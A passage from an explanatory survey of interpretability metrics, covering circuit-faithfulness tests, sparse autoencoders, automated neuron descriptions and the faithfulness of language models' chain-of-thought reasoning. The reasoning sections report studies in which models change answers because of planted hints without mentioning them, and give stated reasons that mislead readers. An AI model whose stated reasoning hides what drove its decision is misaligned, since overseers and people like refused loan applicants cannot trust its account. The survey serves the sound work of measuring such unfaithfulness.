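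- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits in compiled networks, where the correct circuit is known, passed all three tests. None of the four circuits discovered in trained networks passed the equivalence test. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the other two tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The name circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year ("the war lasted from 1973 to 19…") failed all three. Removing about 20 per cent of the name circuit's edges, and about half of the year circuit's, hardly changed their faithfulness.

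In the equivalence and independence tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a circuit can pass when there are too few data to detect a departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the tests miss a real departure.

Their more flexible test avoids this by requiring evidence in the circuit's favour. They drew 100 random circuits to test whether the candidate was more faithful than at least 90 per cent of all such circuits. The candidate had to beat at least 96 of the 100 to establish this at the 5 per cent significance level. The name and year circuits passed against random circuits with 90 per cent of the network's edges, and the other two passed against random circuits with 30 per cent. These circuits are clearly not arbitrary, although they fall short of the ideal.

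A similar test of the damage from removing a circuit was less informative. Under resample ablation, switching off the whole network did less harm on the name and year tasks than switching off only the circuit. Shi and colleagues conclude that this damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

### Resampled data and reworded prompts

A circuit is also an estimate from a finite set of texts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 resamples of each dataset and searched for a circuit in each resample. They measured overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

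| Change to the data | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same texts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New texts from a broader set | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

If two circuits have 100 edges each, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8, or about 89 shared edges, over at least 100 resamples for calling a circuit stable.

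Changing the search settings had larger effects. In one Llama model, overlap with a typical circuit fell to 0.086 on the year task and 0.071 on the name task. But the circuits were tiny, and the 0.071 corresponds to one shared edge between circuits of six and nine edges. Those two circuits also disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of inputs, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour.

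Part of the instability comes from the network itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues computed each edge's effect exactly, it varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many inputs reduces this noise, but edges close to the cut-off can still enter or leave the circuit by chance, much as tied features change rank between runs of SHAP.

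In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) defend circuit-finding against part of this criticism. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the edge's signal moves at that step. When they searched four samples of 1,000 texts each, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness. Resampling noise therefore comes partly from the estimator, and better estimators can reduce it.

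They also argue that the extreme scores on single sentences are largely harmless. If changing the input moves the full model's score by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 2,100 per cent, although the gap is only 0.20. In their experiments, the worst ratios occurred when the full model's score barely changed, while the unnormalised gap tended to be larger when that score changed more. This explanation of the outliers is convincing, and an evaluator can allow for them by reporting the unnormalised gap beside the ratio.

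Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic than the critics about the effect of rewording. They searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. In one case, they patched a circuit taken from another sentence to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap for paraphrases, but they built each circuit from a whole dataset, and averaging can hide differences between templates.

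Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can list every template. They also tested networks trained to have few non-zero connections, which other researchers had found to have smaller circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these networks, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the networks may have been reusing components for several purposes.

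*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures how well circuits with 5 per cent of the edges transfer between versions of GPT-2's name task. An EAP circuit found on sentences with two people had a normalised score of −0.62 on sentences with three (1 would match the full model). But it scored only 0.07 on sentences with two people, so the search had largely failed before the wording changed. Transfer scores should therefore be reported with the scores on the original texts.

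An assurer can rely on evidence about a circuit only for the wordings on which someone tested it. If a lender's model reads applications as free text, a circuit found using applications with one standard wording may not be the one the model uses when an applicant writes a letter.

### Metrics for learned internal features

A circuit made of attention heads says where a computation happens but not what the signals mean. The individual numbers inside a network are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a longer list of units f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original:

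f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU turns negative values into zeros, and training sets the numbers in W, V, b and c. Three standard metrics describe the result:

- Reconstruction error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖², where lower is better.
- The number of active units, often written L0, is the average count of non-zero values in f, and fewer should be easier to read.
- Loss recovered measures how well the network still predicts text when x̂ replaces x.

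Loss recovered has the same form as the normalised circuit score:

(L_empty − L_rebuilt) / (L_empty − L_original)

where L is the prediction loss and lower is better. Suppose the loss is 3.0 originally, 3.3 with the rebuilt activations and 11.0 with zeros in their place. The loss recovered is 7.7/8.0 = 96 per cent. If the evaluator replaces the activations with their average instead, and the loss is then 7.0, the same autoencoder gets 3.7/4.0 = 93 per cent. Both figures sound better than the raw change, since a rise of 0.3 cuts the typical probability of the correct next word by about a quarter.

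These metrics can also give better scores to misleading units. Suppose one unit stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". If the "snake" unit also encodes the first letter, the S unit can stay at zero for that word. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active unit, but anyone who uses the S unit to find words beginning with S will miss "snake". Researchers call this feature absorption.

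*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore added tests of what people can do with the units. One test checks whether a few units are enough to classify texts by a known property. Another switches off units related to, for example, gender and checks whether a classifier of professions stops relying on gender. Others measure absorption, or whether dangerous knowledge can be removed while leaving other knowledge intact. Better scores on the standard metrics did not reliably bring better results on these tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested sets of units, did slightly worse on the standard metrics but much better at separating concepts.

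MIB tests internal features by swapping them between inputs. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If certain features store the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table shows the percentage of such swaps that had the expected effect on easy science questions, averaged over layers. "Answer" is the letter of the correct choice and "position" is its place in the list.

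| Features swapped | Gemma-2, answer | Gemma-2, position | Llama-3.1, answer | Llama-3.1, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the purpose | 88 | 76 | 88 | 74 |
| Selected original activations | 82 | 63 | 85 | 69 |
| Selected autoencoder units | 70 | 54 | 74 | 55 |

The autoencoder units did worse than the activations they were meant to clarify. Mueller and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders, so newer ones might do better.

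*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defends the method as a way to find concepts nobody thought to look for, while accepting that other tools may be better when the researcher already knows what to look for. The defence is reasonable, and it changes what an assurer can claim. An autoencoder that reveals an unexpected use of postcodes gives the lender something to investigate, but finding no unit for postcodes would be only weak evidence that the model ignores them.

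### Scoring a written description of a unit

Someone still has to say what each unit responds to. With thousands of units, researchers usually give this job to a language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, used three steps:

1. A language model reads texts marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description.
2. A second run, given only the description, predicts the neuron's activation on each word of other texts.
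3. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Of the roughly 307,000 neurons they described in a version of GPT-2, only a little over 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler test, in which a judge is given a unit's description and picks out the texts that activate the unit. This takes less computation than predicting every activation, but the result depends on which non-activating texts are included. Suppose a unit responds only to the month of May, and its description is "names of months". If the judge sees 50 texts that activate the unit and 50 random ones, one of which mentions June, it gets only the June text wrong and scores 99 out of 100. If all 50 of the other texts mention other months, it scores 50. To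 detect descriptions that are too broad, an evaluator has to include near misses like these.

Neither test shows what the unit does to the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked descriptions from Bills and colleagues' work and found high error rates even among those with the best scores. Changing the neurons had little or none of the effect that the descriptions implied. A description of when a unit is active may therefore be useless for predicting the effect of switching the unit off.

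### Untrained networks as a control

Comparing a circuit with a random one of the same size from the same trained network controls for size, but it doesn't show whether the method would also produce convincing explanations of a network that has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues warn of such explanations, which they call "dead salmon" artefacts after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish.

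As a control, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and had a language model describe the autoencoders' units. The descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models, and the standard autoencoder metrics were also broadly similar.

Descriptions of an untrained network's units can also score well, probably because the network still passes on information about the current input word. A unit that responds only to "bank" is easy to describe and can exist without any training. If descriptions score 0.80 on average for a trained network and 0.78 for an untrained copy, the 0.80 is little evidence that the network has learned concepts.

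Some units in a trained network may respond to sarcasm or to false statements, which units in a network with random weights are unlikely to single out. But a description score gives such a unit no more credit than one that responds to the word "bank". An evaluator can compare the two networks' units on texts where the same word appears with different meanings, such as "bank" in river banks and savings banks. A unit that separates the meanings depends on context, and the random network shows how many such units appear without training.

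An untrained network is a less suitable control for circuits because it can't do the name task. Its full and emptied scores are both close to zero, so the normalised score divides by a number close to zero. Networks with a known mechanism are a more useful check for circuits.

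## Scoring the reasons a language model gives

A language model can also give reasons for its answer in ordinary words, either as steps before the answer (its chain of thought) or as an explanation afterwards. Non-specialists can read these reasons, unlike a circuit, and a lender could copy them straight into a refusal letter. But the text is just another output of the model, and it may not describe how the model reached its decision.

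A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents what produced the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires the reasoning to reflect how the model decides. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the reasoning, which is possible only if the model writes the reasoning before the answer.

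Faithful reasoning need not be correct or plausible. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of her postcode but writes that her debts exceed the lender's limit. If they do exceed it, the statement is true and convincing, but it isn't why the model refused her. A model that adds up her debts wrongly and shows the faulty sum has given a faithful account of a mistake. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label reasoning from four models, and found every combination:

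| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, 23 per cent of right answers came with unfaithful reasoning, and 48 per cent of wrong answers came with faithful reasoning.

### Mentioning a hint

An evaluator can plant a cause and check whether the reasoning mentions it. She asks each question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, keeps the cases where the model switches to that answer, and computes

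mention rate = switched cases that mention the hint / all switched cases

Suppose a lender's language model assesses 100 applications, then assesses them again with a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If 20 decisions change to refusals and the reasoning mentions the note in 5 of them, the mention rate is 25 per cent.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that planted cues changed answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported mention rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Mention rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

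These rates depend on how mentions are graded. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared several ways of grading the same cases. On hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people, a combination of keyword patterns and a panel of language models found a mention in 883 cases where a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found none. The reverse happened in 2 cases. The model Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the combined procedure and seventh under the single judge, so mention rates from studies with different graders aren't comparable.

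The rate also depends on which text the evaluator reads. Many recent models write a long working text before a shorter final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found references to the hint in the working text of 87.9 per cent of 10,506 switched cases, but in the final answer of only 32.9 per cent. The working-text figure may overstate how often models admit the hint's influence, because it relies on keywords, which can also pick up references that dismiss the hint. Even so, a lender that sends applicants only the final answer should test that answer.

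A model can switch to the hinted answer by chance, so a switch doesn't prove that the hint caused it. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B hints towards the right answer on problems it had failed. When they posed the problems again without hints, it solved 59 per cent of those where it had switched to the hinted answer. The model in their experiment chose its words partly at random. Young set that randomness to its minimum, which reduces the problem. When a model's answers vary at random, an evaluator should repeat the question without the hint to see how often the answer changes anyway.

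### Changing the reasoning

Another kind of metric alters the reasoning and observes the answer, much as a removal metric alters the input. Lanham and colleagues proposed four such tests in 2023, which *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes:

- Early answering cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once.
- Adding a mistake puts an error into one step, and the model rewrites the steps that follow.
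- Paraphrasing rewords the opening, and the model rewrites the rest.
- Filler tokens replace the whole reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as dots.

A changed answer counts in favour of faithfulness in every test except paraphrasing, which preserves the meaning and so should not change the answer.

Step removal gives a finer score. If the reasoning has T steps and leads to the answer a, the score is

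SR = (1/T) Σ | P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except i) |

where P is the probability that the model gives to a, and the sum runs over the steps i. Suppose a model refuses an applicant with probability 0.90 after three steps of reasoning, and the probability becomes 0.90, 0.60 or 0.45 when the evaluator deletes the first, second or third step. The score is (0 + 0.30 + 0.45)/3 = 0.25. As with salary and savings, two steps that contain the same information can hide each other's importance.

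Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied the filler-token test to reasoning that had failed the hint test. They used three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, three sets of multi-step questions, and three hints: a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares marking an option. In every combination, the hint test labelled at least 80 per cent of the cases where the model switched its answer unfaithful. But in many combinations, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in over 20 per cent of these unfaithful cases, and the figure was 60 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares.

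The two results are compatible. Reasoning can affect the answer and still omit the hint that shaped it.

Zaman and Srivastava also used a test that makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time and counts the whole reasoning as faithful if unlearning any step changes the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the cases they could test passed. Longer reasoning is more likely to pass by accident. If unlearning an irrelevant step changed the answer 10 per cent of the time, reasoning with ten such steps would pass about 65 per cent of the time.

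### Predicting other answers

If the reasons are faithful, reading them should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Hase and Bansal tested this with students. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used language models as the predictors and defined the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

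Suppose a predictor sees the model's decision on one applicant and guesses the model's decision on a similar one. If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 85 per cent with it, the gain is 5 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 25 per cent. A negative NSG means the explanations make the predictor less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. In most datasets, each pair was two real records that differed in at most two features. Explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors by 3.8 to 10.8 points, an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. General knowledge about heart disease or income is therefore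 unlikely to account for the whole gain.

Despite the average gain, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors into a wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were swapped. On the income data, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education, but no more common when they differed in sex or race. A lender can't assume that the result for sex and race holds for its own model, but it could repeat the calculation on its own applicants.

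*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did not improve the accuracy of any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain their behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different. Records with a few named features probably suit the test, since an explanation can name the feature that matters. A gain on such records is therefore weak evidence about free-text applications.

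### Step removal and human labels

Since the model's real reasoning is usually unknown, one way to check these metrics is to compare them with human judgements. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful case scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Ties count as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If three faithful cases score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and three unfaithful ones score 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50, the faithful case scores higher in 3 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33.

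Angdembay and colleagues obtained almost the same value on real data. They compared step-removal scores with the *FaithCoT-Bench* labels for 633 pieces of reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The AUROC was 0.349 (95 per cent interval 0.305 to 0.389), so the metric usually ranked unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. The table compares the metric with treating every wrong answer as unfaithful and with asking GPT-4o-mini to judge the reasoning, all on the same cases.

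| Signal | All cases | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Whether the answer is right | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language-model judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Angdembay and colleagues explain the reversal by a capable model's ability to reconstruct missing steps. Asked for 15 per cent of 80, a model may write that 10 per cent is 8, 5 per cent is 4, and the total is 12. If an evaluator deletes one of these steps, a model that can solve the problem works it out again and still answers 12, so its score is close to zero and its reasoning looks unfaithful. A model that has only made up a justification for a given answer may be unable to recover that answer once part of the justification is missing, so its reasoning looks faithful.

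The average scores fit this account. Reasoning that was faithful and led to a right answer averaged 0.230, while the other three combinations of faithfulness and correctness averaged between 0.371 and 0.405. A more direct test would be whether the reversal disappears on problems the model can't solve without writing out the steps.

The difference between causal and explanatory faithfulness may also explain part of the result. If a model reaches the same answer without a step, the answer doesn't depend on that step, so a low score for causal faithfulness is arguably right. The annotators were judging something closer to explanatory faithfulness. The AUROC of 0.349 shows that step removal can't replace their judgement, but it doesn't show that step removal fails to measure dependence on the text.

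In the middle row of the table, knowing only that an answer is wrong gives an AUROC of 0.696, because wrong answers more often had unfaithful reasoning. A detector can therefore score well by spotting wrong answers instead of unfaithful reasoning. Evaluators should report right and wrong answers separately, as Angdembay and colleagues did. For wrong answers, they found no metric that clearly beat guessing, though the language-model judge did.

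Other ways of altering the reasoning also gave mixed results in Shen and colleagues' comparison. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning detected unfaithfulness fairly well on Llama's answers to mathematics problems, with an F1 score of 66.7 compared with 37.4 for random guesses. On GPT-4o-mini's biology answers it scored 15.4, worse than the 37.5 for random guesses. Shen and colleagues think such tests work only when the altered step is critical to the answer, which is more common in mathematics.

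### Models with known reasons

Researchers can avoid human labels by constructing cases in which they know the model's reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by changing what a model treats as fact. One version of the model treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another treats London as the capital. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

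Each metric was scored by its diagnosticity, a measure from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). Given pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful explanation, diagnosticity is the share in which the metric scores the faithful explanation higher. The table shows results for two of the four tasks. CC-SHAP, the last metric, checks whether the input words that matter to the answer also matter to the explanation.

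| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen-2.5-7B | Fact-checking, Gemma-2-9B | Multi-step questions, Qwen | Multi-step questions, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable of the seven metrics tested. It scored above 0.5 on every task and model, but only five of the eight results were statistically significant. Every other metric fell below 0.5 at least once. The filler-token metric worked well for Qwen on fact-checking but scored the unfaithful explanation higher for Gemma, so an evaluator can't assume that a metric tested on one model works on another. On the multi-step questions, no metric did significantly better than guessing.

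The metrics in the table use changes in probability. Versions that only record whether the answer changed had much lower scores, such as 0.008 instead of 0.824 for filler tokens on Qwen's fact-checking. Part of the gap arises because diagnosticity counts ties as failures. A yes-or-no metric decided by a coin toss for each explanation would score 0.25. Near-zero scores therefore mean that a metric rarely distinguished the two explanations, not that it ranked the wrong one higher.

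The method also depends on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the other explanation. It nearly always was in fact-checking, but less than half the time in a task about analogies, so results from that task are weak evidence about the metrics. In the main experiment, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and these were shorter and simpler than the reasoning that current models produce.

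Two other constructed tests gave results consistent with the human labels on perturbation metrics. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) used tasks whose output, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), can reveal which intermediate calculations the model must have made. Angdembay and colleagues report that AUROCs in that study were also below 0.5. In their own test, they compared problems a model had solved unaided with problems on which it switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Step removal had an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. They concede that the design partly explains these results, because the first group contains only problems the model could solve.

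### Are the human labels right?

Shen and colleagues' annotators couldn't observe the models' real reasoning either. They based their labels on signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. A smooth rationalisation leaves few such signs, so the labels may partly measure plausibility. The language-model judge reads the same text and may respond to the same signs, which makes its good results less impressive.

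The two annotators' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But Shen and colleagues measured it after the annotators had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, so the kappa does not show how often two people would agree independently, or whether they would be right.

Some evidence suggests that people are poor at telling which steps in a model's reasoning matter. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which steps influenced a later step, then asked people to pick the influential one. Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority vote was right only 42 per cent of the time. Shen and colleagues' annotators were specialists and judged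 whole texts, so they may have done better, but their agreement with each other doesn't prove it.

The labels also changed between the paper and the release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed. The number of right answers with unfaithful reasoning fell from 185 to 107, although the total number of labelled cases rose. The share of unfaithful reasoning that accompanied wrong answers rose from 52 to 69 per cent. Until July 2026, the documentation also swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. The labels are useful for finding a metric that tends to rank faithful and unfaithful reasoning in the wrong order, especially when constructed cases show the same error. They are too uncertain to show that a metric with an AUROC of 0.75 is better than one with 0.70.

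### The defence of stated reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text can't include everything that influenced an answer, so leaving out a hint need not make the rest false. To test this, they drew many samples of reasoning per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

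Here n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B scored close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, extra samples made little difference to any model's score.

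Zaman and Srivastava take the rising score as evidence of incompleteness. But the formula makes the score rise with k whenever some samples mention the hint and others don't, whatever the reason. If 4 of 32 samples mention it, the score at k = 16 is 95 per cent, although someone who reads only one sample, like an applicant who receives one letter, has a one-in-eight chance of learning about the hint.

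Stronger evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning. Suppose a model refuses an applicant with probability 0.10. Adding the branch manager's note but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving out the note but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

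This is good evidence that stated reasoning is not always added after the decision. It doesn't help a lender that needs to know about the note, because the reasoning passes on the note's influence without revealing it. For that lender, the mention rate is still the relevant measure, provided the grader is accurate. Zaman and Srivastava's grader agreed with their manual labels 80 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 16 per cent of the texts mentioned the hint, and a grader that always answered "no mention" would have agreed 84 per cent of the time. Their main results held when they excluded every text that contained words from the hint.

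Defenders also point to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier studies found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. An evaluator can test for this need by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the reasoning. A large difference is evidence that the model uses the steps to reach its answer, though the steps may still omit some influences on it.

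The metrics measure different things, so improving one may not improve the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trained models to score well on one kind of faithfulness metric and found that the gains carried over unevenly to another. It recommends evaluating the metrics together. An assurer can then match each claim to a metric. A lender that claims its refusal letters would reveal a postcode's influence should change the postcode, keep the cases where the decision changes, and count how many of the letters in those cases mention the postcode. If it claims that the letters help applicants foresee the effect of a correction, it should measure how much the letters improve predictions of that effect.

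## Reliability and validity of the metrics themselves

Step removal, a seemingly sensible test of stated reasoning, usually ranked unfaithful reasoning higher than faithful reasoning when researchers compared its scores with human labels. Most metrics are never checked this way because nobody knows the correct explanations. An evaluator can still check whether a metric gives consistent results when nothing relevant has changed, and whether it agrees with other metrics of the same property. A metric whose results are mostly noise can't be valid, although a consistent metric may still measure the wrong thing.

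### Agreement between images

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) takes its tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. If several examiners grade the same candidates under a reliable scheme, their rankings should be similar. Here, the images correspond to the examiners and the attribution methods to the candidates. The metric scores every method's explanation of each image, which gives one ranking of the methods per image, and these rankings should be similar if the metric is reliable.

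Krippendorff's alpha measures how far these rankings agree:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between images and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

Suppose a metric ranks three methods 1-2-3 on one image and 1-3-2 on another, and the evaluator measures disagreement by squared differences in rank. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 1, so Dₒ, their mean, is 2/3. For Dₑ, the evaluator pools the six ranks (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3) and averages the squared difference over all 15 pairs. Eight pairs differ by one rank, four differ by two and three match, so Dₑ is (8 × 1 + 4 × 4)/15 = 1.6. Alpha is 1 − 0.667/1.6 = 0.58. If the ranking on the second image had been 3-2-1, alpha would be −0.67. With many images and no ties, this alpha is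 almost exactly the average rank correlation between pairs of images.

Tomsett and colleagues applied it to one network that classified 86 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, using all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods and, as a control, an edge detector that ignores the network. For AOPC, one of their metrics, they removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant. When the least relevant pixels go first, the output should fall slowly, so a lower AOPC is better. For the other metric, they removed single pixels and correlated the resulting changes in output with the attributions. They replaced removed pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. The table gives alpha, with the AOPC rows based on 100 removed pixels.

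| Metric | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here is 0.48. Even that value is partly due to the edge detector, which consistently ranked low and so increased agreement across images.

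A low alpha matters most to someone judging a single explanation. Averages over many images can be stable even when single images disagree. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychometrics, the reliability of an average over n images is roughly

nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

With an alpha of 0.37, the reliability of scores averaged over 100 images is 0.98. Two benchmarks of 100 images each would therefore rank the methods almost identically, but the ranking on one image would poorly predict the ranking on the next. Similarly, a lender that chooses the method with the best average score can't assume that it gives the best explanation of a particular loan refusal.

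Alpha can be low even when the metric is reliable, because the best method may really differ from case to case. On the loan model, one-at-a-time scores and Shapley values are identical for an applicant with a salary and no savings, but they differ for an applicant with both. Alpha can't separate this variation from noise in the metric, so an evaluator can measure the noise by scoring the same image several times with new random colours. Any change in the ranking then comes from the metric.

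Tomsett and colleagues also found that the two removal orders gave opposite average rankings. Removing the most relevant pixels first favoured SHAP and gradient×input, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Removing the least relevant first put gradient×input last and favoured the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes importance back through the network's layers. The averages had very narrow confidence intervals, so a small sample can't explain the reversal.

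They suggest two causes. The first is that edge-like explanations give little importance to large areas of one colour, and replacing those areas removes little information. Recolouring the pixels along an edge also leaves the edge visible, so these explanations do badly when the most relevant pixels are removed first. The second is that SHAP and gradient×input give some pixels negative values. Removing the "least relevant" pixels first therefore removes evidence against the predicted class, which should raise the network's confidence. But confidence was already above 0.99 for 59 per cent of the images, so it could barely rise on those. Both methods beat random removal on the 1,600 images with confidence of 0.8 or less, but not overall.

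Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable, and advise users to repeat the checks on their own model and data. The results come from one network and one dataset, so they can't show that the metrics are unreliable everywhere.

### Small and large disturbances

A metric can be perfectly consistent and still useless. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) gives the example of a deletion curve that masks one patch at a time, restoring each patch before masking the next. The order of removal then has no effect on the area under the curve, so every explanation gets the same score. Tests of a metric should therefore also check that its scores change when they should.

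MetaQuantus, the framework that Hedström and colleagues developed, combines both checks:

1. Add noise to the inputs or to the network's weights. A small disturbance leaves the predicted class unchanged, and a large one changes it.
2. Recompute the explanations and their scores, and repeat this several times (five in the published benchmark).
3. Compare the scores before and after, and combine the results into one number between 0 and 1.

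That number is the average of four components, two measured after small disturbances and two after large ones. The first two are the average p-value from a test for a difference between the original and new scores, and how often an explanation method keeps its rank. The other two are 1 minus the average p-value, and how often a score gets worse. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the disturbance had no effect.

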